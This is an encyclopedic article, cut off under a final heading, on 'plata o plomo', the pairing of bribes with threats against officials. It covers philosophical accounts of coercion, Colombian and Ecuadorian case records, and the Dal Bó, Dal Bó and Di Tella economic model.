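# Plata o plomo: bribes backed by threats of violence

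## What "silver or lead" means and how a bribe differs from a threat

*Plata o plomo*, Spanish for "silver or lead", is the choice between taking a bribe and being shot that drug traffickers in Colombia and Mexico have given officials such as judges, police officers and politicians. The phrase now also refers to any offer in which a group promises an official money for complying and threatens harm for refusing. Economists and political scientists are interested in the practice because it combines corruption and violence, which scholars have mostly studied separately.

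Colombian judges and other officials in the antidrug campaign often received the message during their first week in office, according to *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006). For the history of the practice, the paper draws on the journalist Mark Bowden's *Killing Pablo* (2001), an account of the hunt for Pablo Escobar, who led the Medellín drug cartel until police killed him in 1993. Bowden wrote that Escobar's way of dealing with the authorities "soon became known simply as plata o plomo", that the courts were his main target, and that the policy had every official in Bogotá "living in fear or under suspicion". When refusing a bribe can mean death, people start to wonder whether an unharmed judge accepted one. In December 1999 the *Los Angeles Times* described the Mexican version, "the bribe or the bullet", as a choice that traffickers had for years given to allies and enemies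 alike. Bowden credits Escobar with the practice, but neither he nor the newspaper establishes who coined the phrase.

### Bribes, threats and extortion

A bribe is a benefit, usually money, given to an official in return for misusing the powers of the office. A threat is a statement that harm will follow unless the target does what the speaker wants. Extortion is the use of a threat to get something, usually money, from the target. In a plata o plomo offer, the person making the threat offers to pay the target instead. For example, traffickers offer a judge money for a favour, such as dropping a charge, and threaten violence if the judge refuses.

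In *Plan of parliamentary reform* (1817), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that political influence works through "seductive" incentives, some of which operate by pleasure and others by pain. He called the pleasurable kind "bribery" and the painful kind "terrorism", and devoted a chapter to comparing them. Dal Bó and colleagues, who revived the pairing, complain that modern economic theories of lobbying leave out threats. Those theories treat the policymaker as an auctioneer who takes bids from interest groups, always in the form of bribes, campaign contributions or something else attractive. An official in such a theory can turn down every bid and be no worse off.

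### Offers, threats and the baseline

The difference between an offer and a threat is hard to state, because refusing an offer also has a consequence. A baker who sells bread also withholds it from anyone who does not pay. Most later writers start from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which compares a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave them below that baseline. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, a robber who will hurt a passer-by for keeping her valuables makes a threat, because she would normally keep them and come to no harm. A salesman who asks for payment for a holiday makes an offer, because a customer who does not pay normally gets no holiday.

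But "normal" can mean what usually happens (a statistical baseline) or what ought to happen (a moral one), as Maximilian Kiener explains in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick let the recipient's preference decide which baseline applies, and since the slave would rather live in the world without beatings, the proposal counts as a threat. A judge in a violent district can be in a similar position. If gunmen there attack judges whatever they rule, a promise of safety in exchange for an acquittal improves on what the judge could expect, so it counts as a threat only under the moral baseline.

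Some proposals are offers and threats at once. The philosopher Hillel Steiner coined the word "throffer" for them in the mid-1970s, while thinking about the line in *The Godfather* in which a gangster promises to make a man an offer he can't refuse. Complying with a throffer leaves the recipient better off than he would have been in the normal course of events, and refusing leaves him worse off. Steiner's example was a man who will receive £100 if he commits a murder and will die if he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a throffer counts as a threat under the baseline test, because the outcome the recipient likes less is below the baseline.

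### What the official gains and loses

A group might combine a bribe with a threat because the threat lets it pay a smaller bribe. Suppose that waving a shipment through would cost a customs officer the equivalent of 100 in cash, counting a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping the secret and the risk of getting caught. This is the official's cost, and without a threat it is also the lowest bribe the officer will take. A trafficker can pay 100, or pay 50 and threaten the officer with a loss of 50 for refusing.

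| The trafficker's proposal | Officer accepts | Officer refuses | Trafficker's bill if the officer accepts | Trafficker's bill if the officer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in cash | 0 (gains 100, bears a cost of 100) | 0 | 100 | Nothing |
| 50 in cash, threatened loss of 50 | −50 (gains 50, bears a cost of 100) | −50 | 50 | The expense of inflicting a loss of 50 |
| Threatened loss of 100, no cash | −100 | −100 | Nothing | The expense of inflicting a loss of 100 |

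In every row the officer does equally well by accepting or refusing, so a slightly larger bribe or threat would make doing the favour the better choice. A bribe alone leaves the officer as well off as before the proposal, but the mixed proposal leaves the officer 50 worse off, even after counting the bribe. Steiner held that a proposal's force depends only on the gap it creates between complying and refusing, and in every row the bribe and threat add up to a gap of 100.

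On these figures, the mixed proposal fails Steiner's definition of a throffer, because the officer who complies ends up below the baseline. Another philosopher, Robert Stevens, raised the same difficulty with the case of someone who demands a cow in exchange for a handful of beans and will kill the owner for declining. The owner would rather keep the cow and be left alone than accept either outcome, yet the proposal plainly contains an offer as well as a threat. Stevens therefore compared how attractive each action is under the proposal with how attractive it would have been had nobody intervened. Doing the favour unpaid would have left the customs officer 100 worse off, and now leaves the officer 50 worse off. Refusing would have left the officer no worse off, and now also leaves the officer 50 worse off. The favour has become more attractive and refusal less so, which is enough for a throffer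 on Stevens's account. His version fits plata o plomo better, and it implies that evidence in a corruption file that an official took money doesn't prove the official came out ahead.

The last two columns of the table show an asymmetry that the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in his work on bargaining. Someone who makes a promise must pay if it works, whereas someone who makes a threat must carry it out or lose credibility if it fails. A trafficker who expects nearly everyone to give in therefore has reason to rely on lead, and one who expects many refusals has reason to spend more on silver. Dal Bó and colleagues built their formal model on this asymmetry. The loss of 50 is the officer's, and the trafficker's own expense may be much smaller if gunmen are cheap, or much larger if the attack brings in the army.

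In *Bribes and Bullets*, the political scientist Benjamin Lessing (2016) points out that officials might always take the money, so that no one is killed, even if the threat is the reason they accept a sum they would otherwise have refused. The number of murdered officials can therefore badly understate how many worked under threat.

A threat does not always excuse the official who gives in. Nozick required that the wish to avoid the threatened harm be at least part of the person's reason for giving in. A customs officer whose cost was only 40 would have taken the bribe of 50 without any threat, so by Nozick's condition the trafficker did not coerce this officer. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion became the standard treatment, set two conditions. The proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice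 but to give in. Whether a choice is reasonable depends heavily on what giving in and refusing would each involve. Kiener gives the case of a person who will have a window broken unless he or she kills somebody. The threat is wrongful, but it does not excuse the killing. On this view, a judge who drops a smuggling charge to stay alive has a strong excuse, while an official who does so to avoid a hostile newspaper article has a weak one.

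### Lead without bullets

The newspaper article still counts as lead in the formal literature. Dal Bó and colleagues use the word for any harm that a group can inflict on an official who refuses, including physical violence, malicious prosecution and smears in the press. Adam Smith had already observed in 1776 that a member of parliament who opposed the merchants' monopolies, and had the authority to thwart them, could expect abuse, personal insults and sometimes real danger from "furious and disappointed monopolists".

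Legal harassment is so frequent in Latin America that it has a name there, the judicialization of politics. Dal Bó and colleagues cite an extreme case from Malaysia, where police arrested the former deputy prime minister Anwar Ibrahim in September 1998. Amnesty International judged the charges of abuse of power politically motivated and the trial unfair. As examples of pressure through the press, Dal Bó and colleagues cite Britain and Russia. The British politician Michael Portillo hesitated to run for the leadership of the Conservative Party in 2001 because he feared an anti-gay smear campaign. In Russia in the 1990s, seven of the eight largest industrial groups had significant media interests, and *The Economist* wrote in 1998 that these tycoons could "stain the reputation of any minister they choose".

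Dal Bó and colleagues argue that a smear works as long as the public cannot tell a planted accusation from a genuine one. An attack known to come from an interest group could instead suggest that the official is honest. Some officials give in even without fearing personal ruin, because a scandal would bring in a successor with the opposite programme.

These cases are uneven evidence. They come from press reports and advocacy groups, and none of them includes a bribe. Anwar's troubles came from people inside the government, and Portillo had not yet refused anyone anything. The cases show that officials can suffer badly without violence, which is enough to count such harms as punishment under the theory, but they do not show that groups commonly pair smears with cash. Dal Bó and colleagues also argue from the complaints of politicians in peaceful countries, such as Hillary Clinton's talk of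 a "vast right-wing conspiracy" during her husband's impeachment. They reason that if interest groups only offered bribes, nobody would complain, because anyone can decline a bribe without being worse off. This is a good reason to doubt theories that include only bribes, but a weaker reason to believe any particular complaint, since a politician under a deserved investigation also gains by claiming persecution.

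Blackmail with true information is harder to classify. Reporting a crime is legitimate and leaves the criminal no worse off than they ought to be, so by the moral baseline the blackmailer makes no threat. Kiener notes that some philosophers think the wrong lies in linking a permissible act to an unrelated demand. This matters in practice for officials, because accepting a first bribe gives the briber something to reveal.

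### Violent corruption and violent lobbying

Escobar used violence for two different ends. One was to buy off judges in his own cases, and the other was to force Colombia to stop sending suspects abroad for trial. Bowden combines them when he writes, "Death was his strategy against extradition, that and money." Lessing gives them separate names.

Violent corruption is the use of credible threats against police, soldiers and other enforcers to lower the bribes a group negotiates with them. Enforcers can also threaten to arrest the trafficker or seize the shipment, and they charge for holding back. The kingpin of Rio de Janeiro's largest favela reported regularly paying half his revenue in bribes. A manager of a Rio cartel told Lessing in 2010 that if the gang paid the police all they demanded, it would end up working for them, and that when the money ran out the police would get bullets instead.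 Lessing argues that traffickers use bribes and threats together because the threat makes the bribe more attractive, and that only the official has to choose between them. Scholars of the drug trade have often treated bribery and violence as substitutes, reasoning that traffickers pay to avoid a fight.

Some traffickers bribe officials without threatening violence. Escobar's rivals in the Cali cartel described their policy as "We don't kill judges, we buy them". Lessing calls this approach "hide-and-bribe". These groups bribe officials where they can, and when bargaining fails they rely on flight, anonymity and a respectable appearance. They avoid the reprisals that attacks on officials bring, but they pay more for bribes.

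Violent lobbying is the use of violence to make political leaders change a law or formal policy. Lessing's model case is Escobar's campaign of bombings, assassinations and kidnappings of prominent people between 1984 and 1993, which aimed to get extradition banned and eventually succeeded. A ban on extradition protects every trafficker in the country, including those who contributed nothing to the campaign, so each has reason to leave the expense to others. Violent corruption gets a group a cheap agreement with, say, a particular police commander, and only that group benefits. Lessing therefore expects rivalry between cartels to weaken violent lobbying and encourage violent corruption, and thinks the peace among Colombian traffickers in the early 1980s helped Escobar set up the cost-sharing that collective action needed.

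Some attacks on officials fit neither category. A cartel may kill an official because the official can't be bribed, or stage an attack to impress rivals and its own members. Violence against enforcers seems to be more common than bombings, arson and other terror tactics. In Lessing's data on Brazil and Mexico, there were about a third as many media reports of terror tactics as of violence against enforcers, while in Colombia the two were about even. Reporters are more likely to cover a bombing than the shooting of a patrolman, so the real gap in Brazil and Mexico is probably wider. Even Escobar made plata o plomo threats for years before his open war on the state.

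## Case records: threatened judges and mayors in Colombia, and Ecuador in the 2020s

### How the offer reached Colombian judges

Colombia had no public prosecutor in the 1980s. A "judge of instruction" gathered the evidence and decided whether a suspect should stand trial, and many of these judges were poorly paid lawyers just out of law school, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Murder, Threats, Bribery* (1989). A trafficker who wanted a charge dropped therefore knew which judge to approach.

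The newspaper's sources said that drug lords usually began by hiring the best lawyers they could find, including former Supreme Court justices. If the lawyers failed, the traffickers tried a bribe. A foreign diplomat who followed the courts said that a judge who resisted the bribe then received threats, as did the judge's family and friends. "It always comes to that in the end," the diplomat said. In this account the threat followed the bribe, whereas Bowden describes a single choice. The difference matters less once the practice is notorious, because a judge who knows what happened to colleagues will see the offer of a bribe as a warning.

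Judges who talked to reporters usually asked not to be named. In 1988, a judge trying a drug case in Bogotá found a note under her apartment door threatening her and her family unless she acquitted the accused trafficker. Her husband told her to resign, but she stayed in her post. She described no offer of money. NZPA-Reuter's *Judges live in fear* reported that in 1989 a judge in Medellín answered the telephone and heard a recording of a motorcycle braking and then accelerating. Hired killers in the city favoured motorcycles because they could escape on them through heavy traffic.

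Three judges who acted against Escobar himself are known by name. Tulio Manuel Castro Gil implicated him in the murder of a justice minister, and gunmen killed Castro Gil in Bogotá in July 1985. Consuelo Sánchez Durán charged Escobar with ordering the December 1986 killing of the newspaper publisher Guillermo Cano, and she then had to leave the country. Carlos Valencia, an appeal judge, upheld the order to try Escobar for that crime, and gunmen killed him in August 1989. Each case is well documented only from the judge's decision onward. It is much harder to establish whether anyone offered the judges money beforehand, so the cases are better evidence of threats and violence than of bribery.

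### How many judges were threatened

In a 1987 survey of 401 judges by the Instituto SER, a Colombian think tank, 26.7 per cent said they had received bribe offers. Figures for threats are higher. Dal Bó and colleagues cite data from the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of lawyers, that 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats. The national association of judicial employees put the share at about half. When court employees went on strike across the country in 1989, they demanded bulletproof vests, armoured cars, escort motorcycles and metal detectors for court entrances, rather than better pay.

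Judges have every reason to mention a threat and some reason to hide a bribe offer, especially one they accepted, so these numbers don't show that threats were more common than bribes. Many threats also came from people who had no interest in bribing anyone.

The most careful count of the violence is in *Justice for Justice* (Bonilla Pardo 1992), a study sponsored by the International Commission of Jurists. It lists 515 attacks on judges and lawyers, or threats against them, between 1979 and 1991, including 278 murders, 51 attempted murders and 124 death threats. Bonilla Pardo could tie only 272 of the 515 clearly to the victim's work. The link was doubtful in 94 cases, and 149 had too little information to tell. The clear cases involving judges and other legal officials of the state rose as follows.

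| Years | Clear cases a year | Murders and attempted murders a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1982 | 4.25 | 2.75 |
| 1983–1984 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 1985–1988 | 17.25 | 10.5 |
| 1989–1990 | 18.5 | 10 |
| 1991 | 22 | 9 |

Murders and attempts levelled off after 1985 while the total kept rising, so their share of the clear cases fell from about two-thirds to about two-fifths. Perhaps attackers were relying more on threats and less on killing, or perhaps victims had become more willing to report threats.

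The list omits most threats. Even if all 124 recorded death threats had been against judges, there would be fewer than one for every twelve judges in the tally of 1,600. Bonilla Pardo gives the example of Bogotá's juvenile court judges, whose lives were apparently under threat although none had formally reported it.

The number of murdered judges, on the other hand, overstates how many traffickers killed for refusing them. Bonilla Pardo found that government agents, paramilitary groups, guerrillas and common criminals also attacked judges. In January 1989 a death squad stopped a judicial commission that was investigating paramilitary killings near the village of La Rochela. The squad tied the members' hands and shot them, killing two judges and ten of their staff. Accounts of the massacre mention no bribe, and the official in charge of criminal investigation took it as a warning not to investigate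 such crimes. Other judges in the region asked to leave, but he persuaded them to wait for replacements, who he said were hard to find.

### The fight over extradition, 1984 to 1991

Under a treaty signed in 1979, the United States could ask Colombia to extradite traffickers for trial. *Drug Lords and Colombian Judiciary*, a late-1980s article by a law student at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains that traffickers feared extradition more than anything else because they could not "buy or blow their way out of American jails" as they had done at home. The Colombian Supreme Court approved or refused each request, which made its small group of justices the obvious target. According to the article, a justice who honoured an American request faced death.

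There is strong evidence of violence at every stage of this fight, but only patchy evidence of bribery. In 1983 and 1984 the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, pursued the traffickers' aeroplanes, property and chemical supplies. The traffickers used intimidation but also tried to negotiate, contacting the attorney general in 1983 and making a formal written proposal in 1984. Lara Bonilla's murder on 30 April 1984 initially damaged their cause, as President Belisario Betancur's government sent drug cases to military courts and began to use the extradition treaty.

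In November 1985, guerrillas of the M-19 movement seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, where the Supreme Court sat. More than a hundred people died, including 11 Supreme Court justices by the Los Angeles Times' count. Many officials believed that the Medellín cartel had paid the guerrillas to attack. Paid gunmen killed another Supreme Court justice in 1986. That December, the court struck down the law approving the extradition treaty with the United States, on the procedural ground that a minister standing in for the president had signed it. Fear is an obvious explanation for the ruling, but the legal argument was a real one, and bribery could have led to the same result.

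After the murder of the presidential candidate Luis Carlos Galán in August 1989, President Virgilio Barco declared war on the traffickers and resumed extraditions by decree, and bombs exploded on public roads. Barco's successor, César Gaviria, took office in 1990 and offered traffickers shorter sentences and a promise not to extradite them if they surrendered and confessed. Escobar and the Ochoa brothers, fellow leaders of the Medellín cartel, accepted, and the road bombings stopped. In 1991 an elected assembly wrote a new constitution that banned the extradition of native-born Colombians.

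Bowden's remark that Escobar fought extradition with death "and money" does not link the money to any particular vote. The campaign as a whole fits what Lessing calls violent lobbying. By the time the assembly met, the government had already agreed not to extradite traffickers who surrendered, so even proof that Escobar bribed delegates would not show that the bribes decided the outcome.

### Judges without faces

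Colombia also tried to hide its judges' identities. The Statute for the Defence of Justice, a 1990 decree that became permanent law in October 1991, merged the special courts for drug trafficking and terrorism. In this system, "faceless judges" decided cases without revealing their names or faces. According to the Associated Press' *Colombian Judges Fear Vendettas* (1999), the government introduced the protection after cartel gunmen had killed scores of judges. A trafficker who doesn't know which judge has a case can neither bribe nor threaten that judge.

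Anonymous judges put defendants at a disadvantage, because someone who does not know who the judge is cannot find out whether the judge has a grudge against them or a stake in the verdict. In 1992, Alejandro Valencia Villa and Gustavo Gallón Giraldo, who prepared the opening chapter of *Justice for Justice*, objected more broadly to the statutes of this period. The statutes gave civilian and military security agencies wide discretion in collecting evidence, and such powers in the hands of intelligence agencies often led to torture, disappearances and killings. The two argued that restricting defendants' rights had done little against traffickers, and that the abuses fell on opposition activists, members of popular organisations and ordinary citizens.

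Their worry about who would end up in these courts proved reasonable. According to a news story in the Media Awareness Project's archive, *Colombia's 'Faceless Judges' Fear Revenge As Names Go Public*, the system grew to some 30,000 cases, and critics said many of the defendants were not the ruthless criminals it was meant for. Congress decided in 1996 to let the judges' anonymity lapse in 1999. The 57 judges still covered at that point feared that people they had convicted would discover who they were.

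Threats against Colombian courts outlasted the big cartels. *People involved in the justice system*, a recent assessment by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), reports that armed groups still threaten and attack judges in murder cases. It cites the Colombian research centre Dejusticia, which found a "dramatic increase" in judicial workers' requests for protection.

### Threats without bribes: the mayors of 2002

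In 2002 the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), the country's largest guerrilla group, used threats without bribes to try to force local officials out of office. Peace talks with the government had collapsed in February. In early June the FARC said it would treat the mayors and councillors of Caquetá, a southern department, as military targets unless they resigned. Amnesty International's *Colombia* (2002) condemned the ultimatum and the killing of the mayor of Solita, a town in Caquetá, allegedly by the FARC. According to Human Rights Watch, the guerrillas announced that their orders were "to prevent all representatives of the state from functioning".

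The campaign soon spread. Dal Bó and colleagues report that the FARC told 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors to resign, and that within two months it had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned. León Valencia, a former guerrilla turned political analyst, called it "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic". The FARC didn't need many killings to make the threat believable, because guerrillas and paramilitaries had killed an average of one mayor a month over the previous three years.

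*Rebels' brazen bid to paralyze Colombia*, published in the Christian Science Monitor that July, described one ultimatum. A FARC commander telephoned James Lozada, the mayor of Hobo, gave him 72 hours to step down and told him it was nothing personal. Lozada closed his office. Without a mayor to sign contracts, the school canteen shut, the health centre began to run out of drugs, and patients had to buy petrol for the ambulance. The governor refused to accept resignations made under duress, so Lozada remained mayor in name. Other mayors openly defied the FARC. Germán Calderón of Pitalito, the second-largest city in the same department, ignored the deadline and lived with five army bodyguards around the clock.

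The government's refusal to accept resignations made it harder for mayors to comply with the FARC's demand that they resign, but it did not always protect them. In July guerrillas kidnapped a mayor's three-year-old daughter to force him out of office. According to Human Rights Watch, he had already submitted his resignation and the government had rejected it.

A year later the head of the federation of municipalities, Gilberto Toro, counted 560 threatened mayors. In The Christian Science Monitor's *For Colombia's mayors, it's a year of living dangerously*, he said that attacks had killed 13 mayors and 70 councillors since June 2002. Toro argued that bodyguards, armoured cars and relocations had reduced deaths among mayors since the ultimatum, but 13 deaths in about thirteen months matches the newspaper's figure of one a month for the years before. In the department of Caquetá, all 13 mayors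 were working from the departmental capital. Two mayors in Tolima, one who had fled his town and one who had stayed, said they would not run again.

About 48 per cent of the mayors the FARC threatened resigned, but this rate can't be applied to judges, who faced different demands. The FARC wanted mayors out of office, so a mayor who fled was complying. A trafficker usually needs a judge to stay and sign an order, but a frightened judge may flee or resign instead, as several did. Money gives the judge a reason to stay and cooperate, which may be part of why traffickers paid bribes when threats alone might have worked.

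### Ecuador: the Metástasis case

Most records of bribery come from people who refused, but in Ecuador investigators obtained the briber's messages. Their main evidence was the chats on the phones of the trafficker Leandro Norero, together with testimony from people who had worked for him or written to him, according to *Caso Metástasis*, a report by the Ecuadorian news site Primicias. Norero had died in a prison massacre in October 2022. The first arrests came on 14 December 2023, and prosecutors charged 52 people in the case, which they named Metástasis.

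Primicias' *Caso Metástasis* (2024) reports that Norero's network paid bribes and planned attacks and threats so that judges would rule in favour of him and his relatives. The news reports don't establish whether the same judge received both an offer of money and a threat, so the case shows that one group could use both bribes and threats, but not that it joined them in a single offer.

Ten of the accused admitted guilt in exchange for shorter sentences, and four of them got a further reduction for cooperating. María del Mar Gallegos, a criminal lawyer, objected that the court had granted this second reduction before anyone had checked the information, since the people the four had named had not yet stood trial. Her objection is also a reason for caution about the testimony, because the witnesses gained from accusing others. The chats are stronger evidence, since the writers did not expect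 a court to read them.

On 25 November 2024 the National Court of Justice convicted 20 of the 21 defendants on trial. Periodismo de Investigación reports that Xavier Novillo, Norero's former lawyer, received 10 years as the leader of the organisation. The court sentenced Wilman Terán to seven years, raised by a third to 9 years and 4 months because he had been a public servant. According to Radio Macarena's *Estas son las sentencias para Wilman Terán, Pablo Ramírez y 18 personas*, Terán had favoured Norero's interests while he was a judge of the National Court. He later became president of the council that administers Ecuador's courts. His father said that the verdict ignored the evidence. The court also convicted Pablo Ramírez, the former head of the prison service.

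The written judgment, issued in February 2025, ran to 2,985 pages. It ordered the 20 defendants to pay a total of 4 million dollars in reparations, according to Primicias' *Caso Metástasis* (2025). They could still appeal. The court also asked prosecutors to investigate other judges, prosecutors, lawyers and journalists named in the files.

On 16 November 2026, the National Court began hearing the appeal of Terán and eight others against their convictions for obstruction of justice in a separate case, Independencia Judicial, as Diario Correo reported. On 2 December, the United States deported Xavier Jordán, whom prosecutors accuse of collaborating with Norero's organisation. A judge had ordered his trial in October 2024, but it was on hold because Ecuadorian law does not allow courts to try this crime in the defendant's absence. According to La República EC's *Juez Manuel Cabrera legaliza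 la captura de Xavier Jordán* (2026), the court can now set a date.

Gunmen were killing Ecuadorian officials and politicians in the same period. In July 2023 they shot Agustín Intriago, the mayor of the port city of Manta, and that August they shot the presidential candidate Fernando Villavicencio as he left a rally in Quito. Villavicencio had said publicly that a gang leader had threatened him, but he mentioned no offer of money. In January 2024 gunmen killed César Suárez, a prosecutor in Guayaquil who was investigating an armed takeover of a television station. All three murders came after Norero's death, so they cannot explain why anyone convicted in the Metástasis case took his money.

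### What case records cannot show

These records cover officials who were killed, reported a threat, fled, or were convicted. They omit judges who took the money, dropped the charge and told nobody, because both judge and trafficker had reason to keep quiet and a successful deal gave the police nothing to investigate. Norero's phones are an exception, but they show only the dealings that one man put in writing.

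Court files often can't show whether a judge was bribed or threatened, because a bribed judge and an overworked one can produce the same result. Bogotá alone had 150,000 criminal cases awaiting investigation in 1989, and one study found that 70 per cent of Colombian criminal judges did not know what counted as proof of guilt under the law. A drug case might have stalled because of a payment, a threat or the backlog. A judge's refusal of a bribe may not appear in the file either, since a judge can turn down the money and then delay the case out of fear.

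Even when someone proves a payment, it is hard to tell how much the threat influenced the official, because no court or newspaper has information on what the same official would have accepted without it. A low bribe might mean that the judge was afraid, but it might also mean that the judge had few scruples, had little to lose, or was already on the trafficker's payroll. Comparing groups helps only a little. The Cali cartel preferred to buy judges without killing them, but it dealt with different judges over different charges, and those judges also knew what was happening to their colleagues in Medellín.

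## Theory: why a credible threat lowers the price of a bribe

A formal model can compare what the same official would charge for a favour with and without a threat, which no court can do for a real judge. Dal Bó and colleagues published such a model in 2006. In its first stage, people decide whether to seek public office, and in its second, a group that wants a favour approaches whoever got the job. The second stage alone determines the size of the bribe.

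### What the official will accept

The official earns a wage w. The group offers a bribe b for the favour and threatens a punishment p for refusing. Doing the favour costs the official c, which covers conscience, secrecy and the risk of getting caught. An official who accepts ends up with w + b − c, and one who refuses ends up with w − p. The official therefore accepts if

w + b − c ≥ w − p, or b ≥ c − p.

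The wage cancels out because the official keeps it with or without the bribe. (In an extension of the model, an official who is caught loses the wage, so pay matters.) Each unit of punishment the official expects for refusing lowers the smallest acceptable bribe by one unit. For the customs officer in the earlier example, whose cost is 100, a threatened loss of 80 would lower the price to 20.

The group has no reason to offer more than c − p, because any official who is able to accept will do so at that price. A threatened loss of 100 would therefore get the favour for nothing. The group threatens less than that because some officials will refuse, and it then has to carry out the threat.

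### How the group divides the pressure between money and punishment

Only a share γ of officials can accept an offer, and the rest always refuse. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, officials may refuse because they are incorruptible, because a superior or a journalist is watching, or because of some technical obstacle that the group doesn't know about. The group cannot tell in advance which officials will refuse, so it makes everyone the same offer.

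Suppose the favour is worth π to the group. Delivering a bribe costs it βΦ(b), and inflicting a punishment costs it ρΨ(p). The functions Φ and Ψ describe how the expense grows with size. The numbers β and ρ stand for everything in the surroundings that makes bribing or punishing easy or hard, such as bank monitoring or the quality of policing. The group's expected profit is

γ[π − βΦ(b)] − (1 − γ)ρΨ(p).

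The group gets the favour and pays the bribe with probability γ. With probability 1 − γ it gets nothing and bears the expense of the punishment. Substituting b = c − p and looking for the most profitable p gives the first-order condition

γβΦ′(c − p) = (1 − γ)ρΨ′(p).

The left side is what the group expects to save by cutting the bribe by one more unit, and the right side is what it expects to spend by adding that unit to the punishment. The group shifts from bribes to threats until the two sides are equal. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the first small bribe and the first small punishment cost almost nothing, and that each further unit costs more than the one before. Any group that approaches an official will therefore use both, and the bribe and the punishment will add up to c.

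Suppose that a bribe of size x costs the group x²/100, that a punishment of size x costs the same, and that half of all officers can accept. The condition becomes 0.5 × (100 − p)/50 = 0.5 × p/50, so the punishment and the bribe are both 50. The group delivers one or the other, each at a cost of 25, so its expected cost is 25. A 60/40 split in either direction raises the expected cost to 26. With no threat, the group would offer 100 and pay it half the time, for an expected cost of 50.

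The break-even value is the value of π at which expected profit is zero. With bribes only, it is

βΦ(c),

and with threats, where p* is the most profitable punishment, it is

βΦ(c − p*) + [(1 − γ)/γ] × ρΨ(p*).

The group can expect (1 − γ)/γ refusals for every acceptance, so it breaks even only if each favour is worth at least the bribe plus the cost of punishing those refusals. In the example, the break-even value is 100 with bribes only and 50 with threats (25 for the bribe and 25 for the punishments).

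| Situation (official's cost 100) | Bribe | Punishment | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only, any share of corruptible officials | 100 | None | 100 |
| Threats possible, half of officials corruptible | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Threats possible, 80 per cent corruptible | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Half corruptible, punishing costs four times as much | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Half corruptible, bribing costs four times as much | 20 | 80 | 80 |

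The bribe and the break-even value are the same in most rows only because of the round numbers in the example.

The example assumes that a bribe worth 50 to the official costs the group only 25. This could be true of a job for a relative or an introduction to someone powerful, but not of cash. Dal Bó and colleagues note that the group will still combine bribes and threats if bribes cost their face value, provided that large punishments are expensive enough. With cash bribes, half of officers corruptible and the same cost of punishing, the bribe and the punishment are both still 50, but the break-even value rises from 50 to 75. Once more than two-thirds of officers are corruptible, however, the group does best to threaten the full 100 and pay nothing.

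### Corruptible officials are cheaper to threaten

When 80 per cent of officers can accept, the group meets one refusal for every four acceptances. A punishment of 80 costs the group 64, or 16 for each of the four favours, and a bribe of 20 adds 4 per favour. The group can make a severe threat at low cost because it seldom has to carry it out. As the share of corruptible officers approaches 100 per cent, the threat costs almost nothing and the bribe falls towards zero.

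The officers in these two cases have the same scruples and run the same risk of getting caught, yet one bribe is less than half the other. A low bribe is therefore weak evidence of how much the officer who took it respected the law. It may be low because many of the officer's colleagues would have taken it too.

Using the same figures, if half of officers are corruptible, the group punishes half of those it approaches. Each punished officer loses 50, an average of 25 per officer approached. If 80 per cent are corruptible, the group punishes a fifth of those it approaches, and each loses 80, an average of 16. The second district has less violence, although every officer there faces a harsher threat. This illustrates Lessing's point that a count of murdered officials can understate how many were threatened.

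In the model, the group punishes only officials who could not have complied. Every official who is able to take the bribe does so, because the group knows exactly what it takes to persuade each one and offers just enough. Real groups have to guess, so an official who is harder to persuade than the group supposed will refuse a combination of money and threats that would have persuaded a colleague. Some of the Colombian judges who stood firm may have refused for this reason, rather than because they could not be bought at any price. Dal Bó and colleagues say that their results still hold if officials differ in honesty by degrees.

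### Why the official who takes the money still loses

An official who accepts ends up with w + b − c. Since the bribe b is c − p, this equals w − p, the same as an official who refuses. That is why the customs officer in the earlier example lost 50 even after taking the bribe.

The official therefore loses exactly what the group saves on the bribe, which makes public office less attractive to people with good alternatives. There is also some waste when the group punishes an official, because punishment destroys something and gives the group nothing directly, while a bribe only transfers money. The group accepts this waste because the threat saves it more on the officials who accept than it spends on punishing those who refuse.

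### Policing the money or policing the violence

The last two rows of the table compare two ways of hindering the group. Better protection of officials, or courts that are harder to manipulate, would raise ρ. Stricter accounting and auditing would raise β. Multiplying either ρ or β by four raises the break-even value from 50 to 80, so both measures deter the same groups, those that want a favour worth between 50 and 80.

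But the two measures have opposite effects on officials who still get an offer. The officer gets a bribe of 80 and a threat of 20 when violence is hard to use, but a bribe of 20 and a threat of 80 when bribes are hard to hide. Financial controls can thus reduce corruption while making the remaining corruption more frightening. A rise in the going rate for bribes can also be good news, if it happens because groups find it harder to hurt people.

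### More frequent as well as cheaper

Suppose an officer's favour is worth 70 to a trafficker in the district where half of officers are corruptible. With bribes only, the expected profit is 0.5 × (70 − 100), a loss of 15, so the trafficker leaves the officer alone. With threats it is 0.5 × (70 − 25) − 0.5 × 25, a gain of 10, so the trafficker approaches the officer, and even an honest officer must then choose between a bribe and violence.

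Dal Bó and colleagues show with a short argument that this holds generally. A group that can threaten could always set the punishment at zero and do as well as a group that can only bribe. Since it chooses a positive punishment instead, it must earn more, so it can profit from smaller favours.

How much more corruption this produces depends on how many small favours there are. If the values of favours were spread evenly between 0 and 200, half of all groups would make an offer with bribes alone, and three-quarters would if they could also make threats. Since half of the officers cannot accept, the share of officers who do a corrupt favour would rise from 25 to 37.5 per cent. If many groups valued their favour at just above 100 and few valued it at less, the increase would be much smaller. The model predicts that threats increase corruption, but estimating by how much would require data on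 actual favours.

### Tullock's puzzle

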